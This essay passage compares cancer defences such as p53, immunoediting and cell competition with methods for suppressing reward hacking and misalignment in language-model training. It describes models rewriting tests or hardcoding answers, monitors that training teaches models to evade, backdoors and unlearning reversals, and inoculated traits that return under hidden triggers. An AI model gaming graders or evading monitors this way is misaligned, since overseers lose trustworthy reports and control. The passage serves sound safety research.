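García-Cao, García-Cao and Martín-Caballero (2002), in *'Super p53' mice exhibit enhanced DNA damage response*, instead gave mice extra copies of the whole gene, including the DNA that controls it. These mice also responded more strongly to damage and developed fewer cancers, but showed no sign of early aging. *The p53 Super-Hub Architecture* describes how MDM2 kept p53 low in these mice until damage occurred. *Increased gene dosage of Ink4a/Arf results in cancer resistance and normal aging* reports that mice with an extra, normally controlled copy of another pair of tumor suppressors were similarly resistant to cancer and had normal lifespans. The two p53 strains differ in more than timing, so comparing them can't isolate its effect, but the most likely explanation is that a strong response does little harm if it stays off until a cell needs it.

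A developer faces a similar choice. Penalizing every change to a test file would stop a coding model from rewriting tests, but it would also punish the model for correcting a faulty test. A judge that reacts strongly to clear evidence of cheating would do less harm, provided it could distinguish cheating from legitimate corrections.

### What grows back after killing

Removing cells also changes the competition among those that remain. Repeated radiation gives mice lymphoma, a cancer of white blood cells. *PUMA* is one of the genes that p53 uses to trigger apoptosis, so researchers expected mice without it to develop more cancers. *How cell death shapes cancer* reports that deleting *PUMA* instead prevented these lymphomas. The likely reason is that radiation normally kills a large share of the blood-forming cells, and the survivors, some of them damaged, multiply rapidly to replace them.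 Without *PUMA*, fewer cells die, so the survivors multiply less. *Characterizing the role of Phlda3 in the development of acute toxicity* confirmed this protective effect and also found that losing one copy of p53 made the lymphomas appear sooner.

Regrowth may not fully explain the lymphomas. In *Acute DNA damage activates the tumour suppressor p53 to promote radiation-induced lymphoma*, researchers lowered p53 only during radiation, which also reduced later lymphomas. They then killed mature white blood cells with another drug to restore the need for regrowth. Killing these cells had brought lymphomas back in mice without *PUMA*, but here only one of 23 mice developed lymphoma.

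Killing cells also favors those that have lost the means to die. *Irradiation Selects for p53-Deficient Hematopoietic Progenitors* shows that blood-forming cells without p53 partly withstand radiation and then outgrow normal cells. A mutation that normally gives a cell little advantage can therefore become valuable when the body is killing many cells.

The immune system similarly selects for tumor cells that escape it. Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, and a T cell that recognizes an abnormal fragment can kill the cell displaying it. The cells of a young tumor differ in which fragments they display. T cells kill the ones they recognize, and the rest multiply. Immunologists call this process immunoediting, and it may have gone on for years by the time a doctor finds the tumor.

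Robert Schreiber's laboratory demonstrated the effect in 2001. The researchers induced tumors in normal mice and in mice without working T cells, then transplanted the tumors into other normal mice. The tumors from normal mice grew, but the new hosts rejected about 40 percent of those from the immune-deficient mice, which had never been through selection by T cells and were easier to recognize. Tumors can escape T cells by losing the abnormal protein, losing the molecules that display protein fragments, or producing signals that switch T cells off.

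### What developers can remove

A developer can remove as little as the reward for one rollout. Reflection AI did this while training Beam on software tasks. If a rollout passed its tests, a separate model examined the submitted code for shortcuts such as altered tests or answers written directly into the program. If that model found one, the rollout received no credit for correctness, so it earned the same reward as a failed attempt of equal length.

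Denying reward is milder than apoptosis, because the rollout has already finished and the disposition behind it stays in the model. Whether the disposition becomes rarer depends on the other attempts in the group. If some of them succeed without a shortcut, training makes the shortcut less likely. If every attempt either fails or takes a shortcut that the judge catches, they all score zero for correctness, and training does not discourage the shortcut. Polgár and Madas's model spares a uniformly damaged tissue for the same reason. Reflection AI also removed tasks in which it observed new shortcuts, which avoids the problem but loses whatever else the model could have learned from those tasks.

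In training, too, behavior that escapes removal benefits when other instances are removed. Suppose four rollouts in a group of eight pass by taking a shortcut and the other four fail. Without a judge, each shortcut has an advantage of 1. If a judge catches three of them, the fourth is the only success in the group, and its advantage rises to 2.6. The judge reduces the total reinforcement for shortcuts but increases it for the one it misses, much as radiation makes room for the cells that survive it.

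When developers roll a model back to a checkpoint, they return to an earlier copy and lose everything it has learned since, good and bad. Beam's training system could restore a checkpoint and its place in the training data after a hardware or software failure. OpenAI used a rollback to remove an unwanted behavior in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users.

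A rollback fully removes a disposition only if the disposition arose after the checkpoint. Often it was already present at a low level. Under the Beam equation, a favored disposition that climbs from 1 percent of rollouts to 50 percent spends 88 percent of that time below 10 percent. If developers notice it at 10 percent and return to a checkpoint from halfway between the start of the climb and that point, the model will still have the disposition. If they then resume training without changing what the reward favors, it is likely to spread again.

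Pruning deletes selected parameters or whole units from a network, so it most resembles killing cells. It works well if the units that produce an unwanted behavior do little else. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg used it against backdoors, which are harmful responses that an attacker trains into a model and that appear only with a particular trigger. They deleted units that stayed inactive on ordinary inputs. But an attacker who expected this could put the backdoor into units the model needed for ordinary work, so the researchers also trained the model further after pruning. Removing only the unwanted behavior is harder in a language model, where most units probably contribute to many behaviors.

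Unlearning targets a capability instead of particular units. Developers train the model to do badly on selected material, such as instructions for making a weapon, while preserving its performance elsewhere. The result often resembles senescence more than death. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) showed that, for one prominent method, fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples could bring back most of the hazardous knowledge. The method had made the knowledge hard to reach but left it in the parameters, so a small change could release it, as withdrawing the drug released the senescent cells in the mice. Developers can try to make the removal more lasting by distilling the model into a new one after unlearning.

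Software engineers borrowed the idea of apoptosis well before language models became a concern. In the 2000s, the computer scientist Roy Sterritt, working partly with Mike Hinchey of NASA, proposed apoptotic computing, in which a program shuts itself down unless it keeps receiving a signal to stay alive. Many cells likewise die if their neighbors stop sending survival signals. Unlike an ordinary off switch, this design doesn't require anyone to notice a fault, because the program stops if it loses contact or its supervisor breaks down.

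This idea suits a running AI agent or a separate adapter, either of which could expire unless it passed regular checks. It doesn't suit a disposition inside a model, which can't be switched off separately. A faulty agent might also keep running if the checks didn't detect its faults.

### When a shortcut still pays

Suppose honest work on a task succeeds six times in ten, for an average reward of 0.6. A shortcut gets a reward of 1 if the judge misses it and 0 if the judge catches it. If the judge catches a fraction c of shortcuts, their average reward is 1 − c, so the judge must catch more than 40 percent of them before training disfavors them.

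The required catch rate rises with the difficulty of the task. If honest work succeeds nine times in ten, the judge must catch just over 10 percent. If it succeeds three times in ten, the judge must catch more than 70 percent. Wrongly rejecting a tenth of honest successes also raises the required catch rate, from 40 to 46 percent, because it reduces the reward for honest work from 0.6 to 0.54.

An average catch rate can be misleading because some shortcuts are harder to catch than others. Suppose nine in ten shortcuts are crude and the judge catches them 90 percent of the time, while the rest are subtle and it catches them 30 percent of the time. The overall catch rate is 84 percent, far above the requirement. But the crude kind earns 0.1 and the subtle kind earns 0.7, which is more than honest work earns. Training will therefore make the crude kind rarer and the subtle kind more common.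 If nothing else changes, the catch rate will fall toward 30 percent even though the judge has not changed. This is a small-scale version of immune editing. Experiments in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) also showed that training against a detector can favor the behavior it misses.

Subtle unwanted behavior, like any rare behavior, spreads slowly at first, which gives developers some time to respond. Reflection AI used this time to revise the judge's instructions during the run as the model discovered new shortcuts. So the first version hadn't covered everything, and developers can't write an instruction about a shortcut they haven't noticed.

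Reflection AI also monitored Beam's written reasoning for signs of an intention to cheat, but did not apply direct training pressure to it. Training is less likely to select against a warning sign that doesn't affect the reward, so the sign is more likely to stay informative. The immune system has no equivalent, because a T cell that recognizes a tumor cell usually tries to kill it, so detection adds to the selection against recognizable tumor cells.

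### Several checks or one check repeated

If three checks each miss 10 percent of faults and their misses are independent, only one fault in a thousand gets past all three. If all three miss the same faults, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single check.

Some of the body's checks on cancer work independently of one another. The p53 system responds to damage inside a cell, T cells respond to what the cell displays, and the lining of the intestine sheds old cells whether or not they are faulty. A mutation that disables p53 doesn't by itself hide a cell from T cells. Natural killer cells, another part of the immune system, attack cells that display too few of the molecules T cells rely on, so a tumor cell that escapes T cells by losing these molecules becomes more exposed to natural killer cells.

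Arrest, senescence and apoptosis all rely heavily on p53, so they are less independent than they look. *The p53 Super-Hub Architecture* describes the protein as a single point of failure. Each response still contributes something. In mice already prone to lymphoma, *Dysfunctional telomeres induce p53-dependent and independent apoptosis* found that full protection required both apoptosis and the arrest of cell division. However, in *Loss of p53-mediated cell-cycle arrest, senescence and apoptosis promotes genomic instability*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2016) studied mice with an altered p53 that could trigger none of the three responses. They point out that this loss doesn't directly lead to tumors, and argue that biologists need to rethink how p53 prevents cancer.

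Several graders can share the same weakness. A second copy of a gene protects a cell because a mutation usually damages only one copy, but a second copy of a judge protects a training run much less, because a rollout that fools one will usually fool the other. When Reflection AI vetted its software tasks before training, it had a model judge each criterion three times and rejected a task after any valid negative answer. If a single call misses a flawed task 20 percent of the time at random, all three calls miss it less than 1 percent of the time. Repeated calls do little to catch a flaw that the model never detects. They also reject more good tasks. If one call wrongly rejects 5 percent of good tasks at random, three calls reject about 14 percent.

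Using judges from different companies should help, but it is hard to tell how much. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, a third judge agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 96.4 percent of runs and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 93.5 percent. Neither of those two was significantly more lenient toward agents from its own family. This suggests that favoritism isn't a large problem, but it doesn't show that the judges make independent errors. Two judges that are each right 97 percent of the time would agree on about 94 percent of runs if their errors were unrelated, and judges with the same blind spots could agree just as often.

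The pattern of a judge's errors may matter more than their number. Wong and colleagues compared realistic judges with artificial ones that made random mistakes. The artificial judges matched or outperformed the realistic ones at suppressing shortcuts, even when they were less accurate before training. A consistent mistake rewards the same behavior every time, so selection favors that behavior more than it would if the mistakes were random.

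Checks are most independent when they work by different means, and some don't need to recognize the fault at all. Reflection AI tested all submitted code in a fresh environment, so that changes the model had made to its own workspace could not carry over into the grading. The system could also treat a rollout as failed if the judge was unable to review it, so that a judge breakdown could not lead to a reward. Like the shedding of the intestinal lining, these measures work just as well against shortcuts nobody has thought of, but each blocks only one route to an unearned reward.

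## Taking away the advantage of a faulty cell or disposition

A body or a developer can take away a fault's advantage without removing the fault. A mutant cell that divides no faster than its neighbors is no more likely to take over than they are, and a disposition that earns no more reward than the alternatives does not tend to spread.

### Growth on outside signals

A bacterium divides whenever it has enough food, but most cells in an animal also need a signal from other cells. Cells send this signal by releasing proteins called growth factors, which attach to receptors on the receiving cell's surface. The receptor then activates a chain of proteins inside the cell, including the one that *Kras* codes for, and the chain turns on the genes for division. Without growth factors, normal cells in a laboratory dish stop dividing even with plenty of nutrients. Because the surrounding tissue controls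 how often a cell divides, a mutation that only makes the cell better at using food gives it little advantage.

Other controls depend on the cell's position. Normal cells in a dish divide until they cover the bottom in a single layer and then stop, which biologists call contact inhibition. Crowding keeps YAP, a protein that promotes growth, out of the nucleus, where it would turn on genes for division. Cells in surface layers also need the survival signals produced by attachment to the material beneath them, and a cell that comes loose undergoes apoptosis. In 1994 Steven Frisch and Hunter Francis named this kind of death anoikis, from the Greek for homelessness. Anoikis makes it hard for a stray cell to start a colony elsewhere in the body.

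A mutation can defeat these controls by supplying the signal from inside the cell. The cancer-causing form of the *Kras* protein stays active without a growth factor, and some tumor cells make the growth factor they respond to. But such a mutation gives a cell an advantage only where the signal is scarce. In a dish with abundant growth factor, normal cells already divide at full speed, so a mutant that makes its own growth factor has almost no advantage over them, but it outgrows them if the supply drops.

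### Programs made of competing rules

In training, the outside signal is the reward. A part of a learner that could write its own reward would resemble a cell that makes its own growth factor. This happened around 1980 in Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to look for interesting ideas and could also write new heuristics. Each heuristic had a score called Worth, which rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery. One new heuristic soon reached almost the highest possible Worth. Lenat found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers.

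Lenat couldn't forbid the trick, because the heuristics could change Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He solved this with a small core of code that they couldn't change. Developers of language models get similar protection by calculating the reward outside the model. The model then can't edit its score, but it may still fool the grader.

Unwanted rules also spread in the classifier systems John Holland devised in the 1970s, even though those rules couldn't edit their own scores. A classifier system is a population of simple rules, each with a condition and an action. Rules whose conditions match the situation bid for the right to act. A winner gives its bid to the rules that acted just before it and receives whatever credit comes next, so credit passes back from the final reward to the early steps. A rule's accumulated credit, called its strength, determines how much it can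 bid and how often the system copies it.

Some rules were parasites that contributed nothing but could still receive a share when several active rules split a reward. Others were too general. Suppose a robot meets two situations equally often. In the first, turning left gives a reward of 1,000. In the second, turning right gives 100 and turning left gives nothing. A rule that always turns left averages 500, while the correct rule for the second situation averages 100. The over-general rule therefore outbids the correct one in the second situation, and it leaves more copies.

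Stewart Wilson's XCS, published in 1995, based a rule's fitness on accuracy instead of reward. Each rule predicts its reward, and the system favors rules that predict more accurately than other rules for the same situation. The always-left rule predicts 500 and is off by 500 every time. The correct rule predicts 100 and gets 100, so it spreads even though its reward is a fifth as large. Group relative policy optimization is partly similar because it compares a rollout only with others on the same task. High scores on easy tasks therefore don't give a habit an advantage over a better approach to a hard task.

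Eric Baum's Hayek system, from the late 1990s, used property rights to deal with parasites. Its agents were small programs with money. One agent at a time owned the right to act and collected any reward, while the others bid to buy that right from it. An agent that bought the right and did nothing useful could generally resell it for no more than it had paid, so it couldn't profit for long. Trades moved money between agents but never created any. In 2000 Baum and Igor Durdanovic reported that such an economy, starting from random code, learned to solve almost all random block-stacking problems with stacks 200 blocks high. Competing methods solved stacks of at most eight blocks.

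XCS and Hayek improved how credit moved among the parts of a learner, but they couldn't correct a faulty reward. If a learner can always earn the reward by rewriting the tests, a rule that rewrites them predicts its reward perfectly, and XCS counts it as accurate. Both designs also need parts with separate records of credit, which the dispositions of a language model don't have.

### Mutant clones in healthy tissue

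Signals from the tissue don't hold back every mutant cell. In *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age*, Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues (2018) studied nine deceased organ donors aged 20 to 75 with no known esophageal disease. They cut the lining into 844 small pieces and sequenced 74 cancer genes in each. In middle-aged and elderly donors, 12 to 80 percent of cells had a mutation in *NOTCH1*, a gene that helps these cells differentiate, and 2 to 37 percent had one in *TP53*, the gene for p53.

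The researchers separated selection from chance by comparing mutations that alter a protein with silent mutations, which don't. Mutations that cut a protein short appeared in detectable clones 8.6 times as often as expected from the rate of silent ones, so selection accounts for about 88 percent of them. Esophageal cells had only about a tenth as many mutations as cells in sun-exposed skin, yet the esophagus had a higher density of cancer-associated mutations because strong selection more than made up for the smaller supply.

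A mutation that spreads well through normal tissue isn't necessarily the one most likely to lead to cancer. In five of the six older donors, *NOTCH1* mutations covered roughly 30 to 80 percent of the lining, but they occur in only about 10 percent of esophageal squamous cancers. *TP53* mutations appear in a minority of normal cells but in over 90 percent of these cancers.

Experiments on mice suggest how a clone can spread and remain harmless. *Cell competition*, a review of Notch mutants, describes mice in which researchers blocked Notch signaling in some cells of the esophagus. The mutants replaced every normal cell, yet the mice were healthy and free of esophageal tumors a year or more later. The mutants had spread by producing more dividing cells than maturing ones. Once they filled the tissue, they produced the two in equal numbers again, possibly because of crowding. As in the replicator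 equation, a trait's advantage over the average disappears once every cell has the trait.

Such clones can also displace early tumors. Colom, Herms and colleagues (2021), in *Mutant clones in normal epithelium outcompete and eliminate emerging tumours*, followed microscopic tumors in the mouse esophagus. Most soon disappeared because mutant clones in the surrounding tissue pushed them out. The researchers found no sign that the tumor cells were dying, dividing more slowly or under attack by the immune system. More tumors disappeared when the researchers introduced highly competitive clones, and fewer did when they used a drug to inhibit the competition. The change in both directions is strong evidence that competition was the cause.

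The protection has limits. The Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Mutated cells drive out early tumours from the oesophagus* (2021) reports that it applied to tumors of up to about 100 cells, and that researchers had not yet tested for it in human tissue. Some tumors survived, and their DNA showed signs of selection. Competition can also favor the tumor. *Cell Competition Drives the Growth of Intestinal Adenomas in Drosophila* reports that healthy clones in fly guts reached only about a quarter of their expected size alongside tumors lacking *APC*.

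### When a mutation pays

The cancer biologist James DeGregori argues that mutations are less advantageous in well-adapted tissue. Evolution has fitted young stem cells to the conditions of a young body, so most changes make them worse at competing there. Aging, smoking and inflammation alter those conditions. Normal cells then do worse, and a mutation that was useless or harmful before may help a cell compete. On this view, keeping the tissue healthy suppresses cancer even if the number of mutations stays the same.

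In 2015 Curtis Henry, DeGregori and colleagues tested this on mouse cells that develop into antibody-producing white blood cells. Cells with cancer-causing mutations had a greater advantage in old mice than in young ones, and reducing inflammation in the old mice largely prevented this increase. The *p53* mutants in mouse crypts, which had an advantage only in inflamed intestine, also fit the argument. *Cell competition and cancer from Drosophila to mammals* explains that high insulin in flies can turn certain mutant cells from losers into winners. The diabetes drug metformin suppressed the resulting tumors.

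However, *Kras* and *Apc* mutants had a large advantage even in healthy mouse crypts, so good conditions don't neutralize every driver mutation. Favored clones cover less than 10 percent of the esophagus in people in their twenties and up to 80 percent after sixty, according to *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Molecular Continuity in Pathogenesis of Squamous Cell Carcinoma*. This increase is also hard to interpret as evidence, because deteriorating tissue and forty more years of growth could each explain it.

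A shortcut's advantage likewise depends on how often honest work succeeds, so developers can reduce that advantage by choosing tasks that the model can usually do honestly. They can't rely on this entirely, because a model learns little from tasks it has already mastered.

### Asking for the unwanted behavior

Reflection AI reduced the advantage of some bad habits by changing the reward. Developers can use inoculation prompting when they can't easily fix the reward or clean up the training data. In the training prompts, they tell the model to behave in the unwanted way, and they leave that instruction out when they use the model.

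The reasoning resembles that for the dish with abundant growth factor. Suppose a single logit controls whether a model answers in Spanish. In supervised fine-tuning, each Spanish example raises the logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives to Spanish. Without an instruction, p might be 0.01, so 1 − p is 0.99. With an instruction to speak Spanish, p might be 0.95, so 1 − p is 0.05 and each example raises the logit about a twentieth as much. The prompt already supplies the trait, so building it into the parameters gains little.

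In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When the model answered other questions without the instruction, it almost never used Spanish but still often used capitals. The instruction also weakened the learning of capitals in GPT-4.1, though not in a smaller Qwen model.

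They also tried the method on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misbehavior after training on three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behavior. With the insecure code, a similar-looking instruction that didn't mention any fault had no such effect, so the meaning of the prompt mattered.

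Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found reductions in unwanted behavior in four other settings, including writing code to pass only the visible test. Instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behavior before training generally gave better protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the model hadn't learned to follow instructions, and none of the prompts drew out the behavior.

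Changing one word of the instruction could change the results. When the researchers trained a model on conversations in which the user was always right, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced its later flattery much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Preliminary experiments suggested that the protection weakened with longer training in two settings. Two of the six models also became more willing to misbehave when asked.

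### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an inoculation prompt gives the model permission to cheat. This makes cheating more frequent without reducing the reward for it, so training reinforces cheating more often. The hope is that training will reinforce a different disposition. A model that cheats with permission is following instructions, so the reward may strengthen obedience instead of a willingness to cheat against the developer's wishes.

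*Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of cheating on arithmetic puzzles, found the intended effect in two Qwen models, which cheated in nearly 100 percent of attempts with the prompt and almost never after the researchers removed it. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues used the method in Anthropic's own training environments and reduced emergent misalignment from cheating by 75 to 90 percent. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has since used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The same paper cites work by Wong and colleagues in which the method only partly protected against cheating itself.

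A replication by the UK AI Security Institute was less encouraging. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), trained a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model with six versions of the prompt. The model learned to cheat under all six, and fastest when the prompt asked it to. Models trained with inoculation prompts had the highest rates on two tests of broader misbehavior. Training included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which may have reduced misalignment in every run and made the versions harder to compare. The result casts doubt on how widely the benefit applies, but with only one run per version, it doesn't refute Anthropic's finding.

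### Traits that return with the right prompt

Inoculation can leave a trait in the model and tie it to certain prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The models behaved well without a system prompt, but misbehaved under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

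Another experiment trained models on data that had previously led GPT-4.1 to identify as Adolf Hitler in 31 percent of answers to a question about its name. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without it, seven of ten inoculated models gave that answer at most 1 percent of the time, but the rate was close to 100 percent when the prompt was present. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters produced substantial rates, although the results varied widely between runs.

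This is a serious drawback for a method meant to suppress cancer-like dispositions, because it may turn a common, visible fault into a rare one that later training hardly affects. Diluting bad data with good has a similar effect. When Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, the models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt asked for answers formatted as code.

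Training a model on its own outputs, as reinforcement learning does, helps in some cases. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When the answers came from GPT-4.1 itself, harmless and opposite prompts no longer triggered broader misbehavior. The exact inoculation prompt still triggered it in about 12 percent of responses, compared with 22 percent when the answers came from another model. Training on its own outputs didn't substantially help Qwen3-32B.

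Researchers have also tried to control the trigger:

- *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds clean examples to the training data, which narrows the range of triggers and preserves more of the desired traits. A variant ties the unwanted behavior to a password that developers can block after release.
- *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented word to mark a kind of quarantine. Ordinary synonyms of the word, and prompts that negated it, often still triggered misbehavior.
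- *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) mixes in examples in which the model reports on itself. This generally worked better than inoculation alone, and combining the two reduced the leakage to similar prompts. At the highest proportion tested, it required 50 percent more training examples.

### Supplying the trait without a prompt

In preventative steering, researchers first compare a model's internal activity when it shows a trait, such as flattery, with its activity when it doesn't. The average difference is called a persona vector. During fine-tuning, they add a multiple of this vector to the activity at one layer, so the model shows the trait without any change to its parameters. They stop adding it when training ends.

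Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi recommended the method in 2025 because it preserved scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested whether it also preserved a model's refusal of harmful requests in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026). They fine-tuned three models on data showing either flattery or hallucination (invented facts). Without steering, training raised the trait to between 89 and 100 percent. The table shows the trait's level after training with the strongest steering, and the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench.

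| Model and trait | Trait with steering | Harmful requests, no steering | Harmful requests, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, hallucination | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen 7B, hallucination | 77% | 72% | 4% |
| Qwen 14B, hallucination | 70% | 91% | 6% |
| Llama 8B, flattery | 28% | 8% | 12% |
| Qwen 7B, flattery | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen 14B, flattery | 76% | 48% | 48% |

Steering only partly suppressed the traits. It affected refusals of harmful requests far more than hallucination, and mostly increased them, perhaps because it counteracted damage from the fine-tuning data. But the Llama model trained on flattery refused slightly fewer harmful requests after steering, and scores on other safety tests sometimes moved in the opposite direction from refusals. MMLU scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these changes. Each result comes from a single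 run, so the small differences are unreliable.

Riché and colleagues replaced the prompt or vector with an adapter. They trained one adapter on the unwanted trait alone, froze it, and attached it while training a second adapter on the task. They then discarded the first adapter and kept the second. A frozen adapter with random parameters gave almost no protection, so the benefit came from supplying the trait.

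The adapter also did well in three cases where a prompt couldn't draw out the trait: a cipher the model didn't know, hate speech it refused to write, and flattery in a model that followed instructions poorly. Prompting was among the weakest methods in these cases, and preventative steering did well in two of them. In three other setups where prompting left hidden triggers, the researchers found no new ones with the basic adapter. This may be because the adapter had been removed, so no prompt could switch it on.

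Across nine setups, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but preserved less of the desired ones than prompting or steering did. Versions that preserved more also left more triggers, and the margins of error were too wide to show how much better adapters are overall. Adapters also require examples of the unwanted trait, and inoculation prompting requires a description of it, so a developer can't use either against a disposition that nobody has thought of. A crowded tissue, by contrast, can displace a tumor without identifying what is wrong with it.

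## DNA repair and regularization

DNA repair reduces the number of mutant cells that arise, so the body has fewer to kill or restrain and somatic evolution has fewer variants to act on. AI developers have no exact equivalent, but they use several kinds of regularization, which are additions to training that restrain a model's parameters or behavior. They usually do this to improve performance on new data or to make training more stable. Any effect on unwanted dispositions is a by-product and varies by method.

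### How repair limits mutation

DNA has two strands, and the sequence of each determines the sequence of the other. If only one strand is damaged, enzymes can cut out the faulty stretch and rebuild it from the opposite strand. A break through both strands is more dangerous because neither is intact at that point. The cell can rejoin the ends directly, which often loses some bases, or it can copy the missing sequence from a matching piece of DNA. Damage becomes a permanent mutation if the cell repairs it wrongly or copies its DNA before repairing it.

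Better repair disproportionately reduces cancers that need several driver mutations. If three particular mutations must occur in one lineage, halving the mutation rate makes the full set about eight times less likely.

Cagan, Baez-Ortega and colleagues sequenced 208 intestinal crypts from 56 animals of 16 species for *Somatic mutation rates scale with lifespan across mammals* (2022). The cells of a crypt all descend from one fairly recent stem cell, so the mutations they share record what that lineage has accumulated. Human crypts gained about 47 single-letter changes a year and mouse crypts about 796. Lifespans differed 30-fold between species, but the estimated number of changes by the end of life differed only threefold, from about 1,800 to 5,400. A human crypt has about 3,900 changes at age 84, compared with the roughly 67,000 it would have at the mouse rate.

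Once the researchers accounted for lifespan, body size explained no significant part of the remaining differences in mutation rate. Giraffes and naked mole-rats, for example, live about equally long and have similar mutation rates, although a giraffe weighs some 23,000 times as much. Large animals must therefore have other ways to protect their extra cells.

Slower cell division in long-lived species, rather than better repair, might explain these correlations. Cagan and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because division rates don't explain most of the differences in mutation rate between human tissues. They also found that several kinds of mutation became rarer as lifespan increased, which suggests that evolution improved more than one repair process. The pattern may not hold in every tissue, though. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* describes a parallel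 study in which human blood stem cells had many more mutations at the end of life than mouse blood stem cells did.

Direct measurements of repair support the same conclusion, at least for double-strand breaks. *Molecular evolution of animal aging* reports that cells from longer-lived rodents repaired these breaks more efficiently, in a comparison of 20 species with maximum lifespans from 3 to over 40 years. Nucleotide excision repair, which removes sun damage and some other kinds of DNA damage, varied with the animals' sun exposure but not with their lifespan.

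The bowhead whale can live for more than 200 years and weigh over 80 tonnes. In *Evidence for improved DNA repair in long-lived bowhead whale*, Firsanov, Zacher and colleagues (2025) found that its fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell, needed four engineered mutations to become cancerous, while human fibroblasts needed five. The researchers had expected the whale cells to need more than human cells. The whale cells were also no quicker to die after damage, so the whale doesn't appear to share the elephant's defense.

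The difference was that whale cells repaired double-strand breaks more often and more accurately than human, cow or mouse cells did. When the researchers cut the same gene in cells from all four species, the whale cells had the largest share of copies with no change at the cut. Whale tumors grown in mice also had fewer new mutations than human or mouse tumors. Part of the explanation is CIRBP, a protein abundant in the whale. Human cells that made large amounts of the whale version repaired breaks better, and fruit flies with extra CIRBP lived longer and survived radiation better.

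*Insights into a long life without cancer*, a commentary on this work, describes the strategy as preventing mutations instead of tolerating them. Prevention has an advantage over the elephant's method because a repaired cell doesn't need to be replaced. But most human cancers begin in surface layers, not in fibroblasts, and Firsanov and colleagues haven't shown that whale cells in those layers behave the same way.

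### Restricting the directions of change

Repair enzymes restore the original DNA sequence whether or not the change would have helped the cell. This suits a tissue, but a training method that undid every change would prevent learning. A developer can therefore only try to block some kinds of change and allow others.

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restricted the direction of each training update. A model with billions of parameters can change in billions of independent directions, but they argue that healthy training follows a stable path through only a few of them. In runs where a model learned to exploit shortcuts, the main directions of change shifted much more than in clean runs. Confining updates to a reference set of clean directions delayed the use of shortcuts and better preserved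 performance on mathematical problems.

Of the methods discussed here, this one comes closest to reducing the supply of variants. But it only delayed the shortcuts, and it depends on a trustworthy set of directions. A cell can use the other strand of its DNA as a reference, while a developer has to find a reference. The method also would not filter out a shortcut that uses the same directions as honest learning.

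### Weight decay and competing circuits

Weight decay shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each update, so a parameter stays large only if training keeps pushing it back up. In its simplest form, the method adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared parameters.

The best-known evidence of its effect on selection comes from grokking, or delayed generalization. Researchers trained small networks on tasks such as adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 113. A network would soon answer all its training examples correctly but fail on new ones. After much more training, it would start to answer the new ones correctly too.

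*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to competition between two circuits, or internal mechanisms for producing answers. One memorizes the training examples, and the other generalizes by working out the sum. The memorizing circuit forms faster, but the generalizing one is more efficient, meaning it gives equally confident answers with smaller parameters. If its parameters are half as large, its penalty is a quarter as large. Once both circuits exist, training can reduce the loss further by strengthening the efficient one and letting the other shrink.

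Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorizing circuit needs larger parameters for every additional example, while a generalizing circuit doesn't. Below some critical number of examples, memorizing should therefore be more efficient. To test this, Varma and colleagues took networks that answered everything correctly and trained them further on part of the same data. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the other examples fell almost to zero, even though nothing in the new training contradicted the general solution. They called this ungrokking. The final accuracy was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried. They had predicted this, because stronger weight decay doesn't change which circuit is more efficient.

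The theory is incomplete, because networks sometimes generalize late without any weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledged this and suspected that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker tendency. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) reject weight decay as a primary explanation, because their networks generalized without it while their parameters grew. But those networks were learning from a teacher model that had already generalized on a related task. Without the teacher, networks with no weight decay failed to generalize in 15,000 rounds of training. The experiment shows that networks can reach the general solution another way, which is a weaker conclusion than the one they draw.

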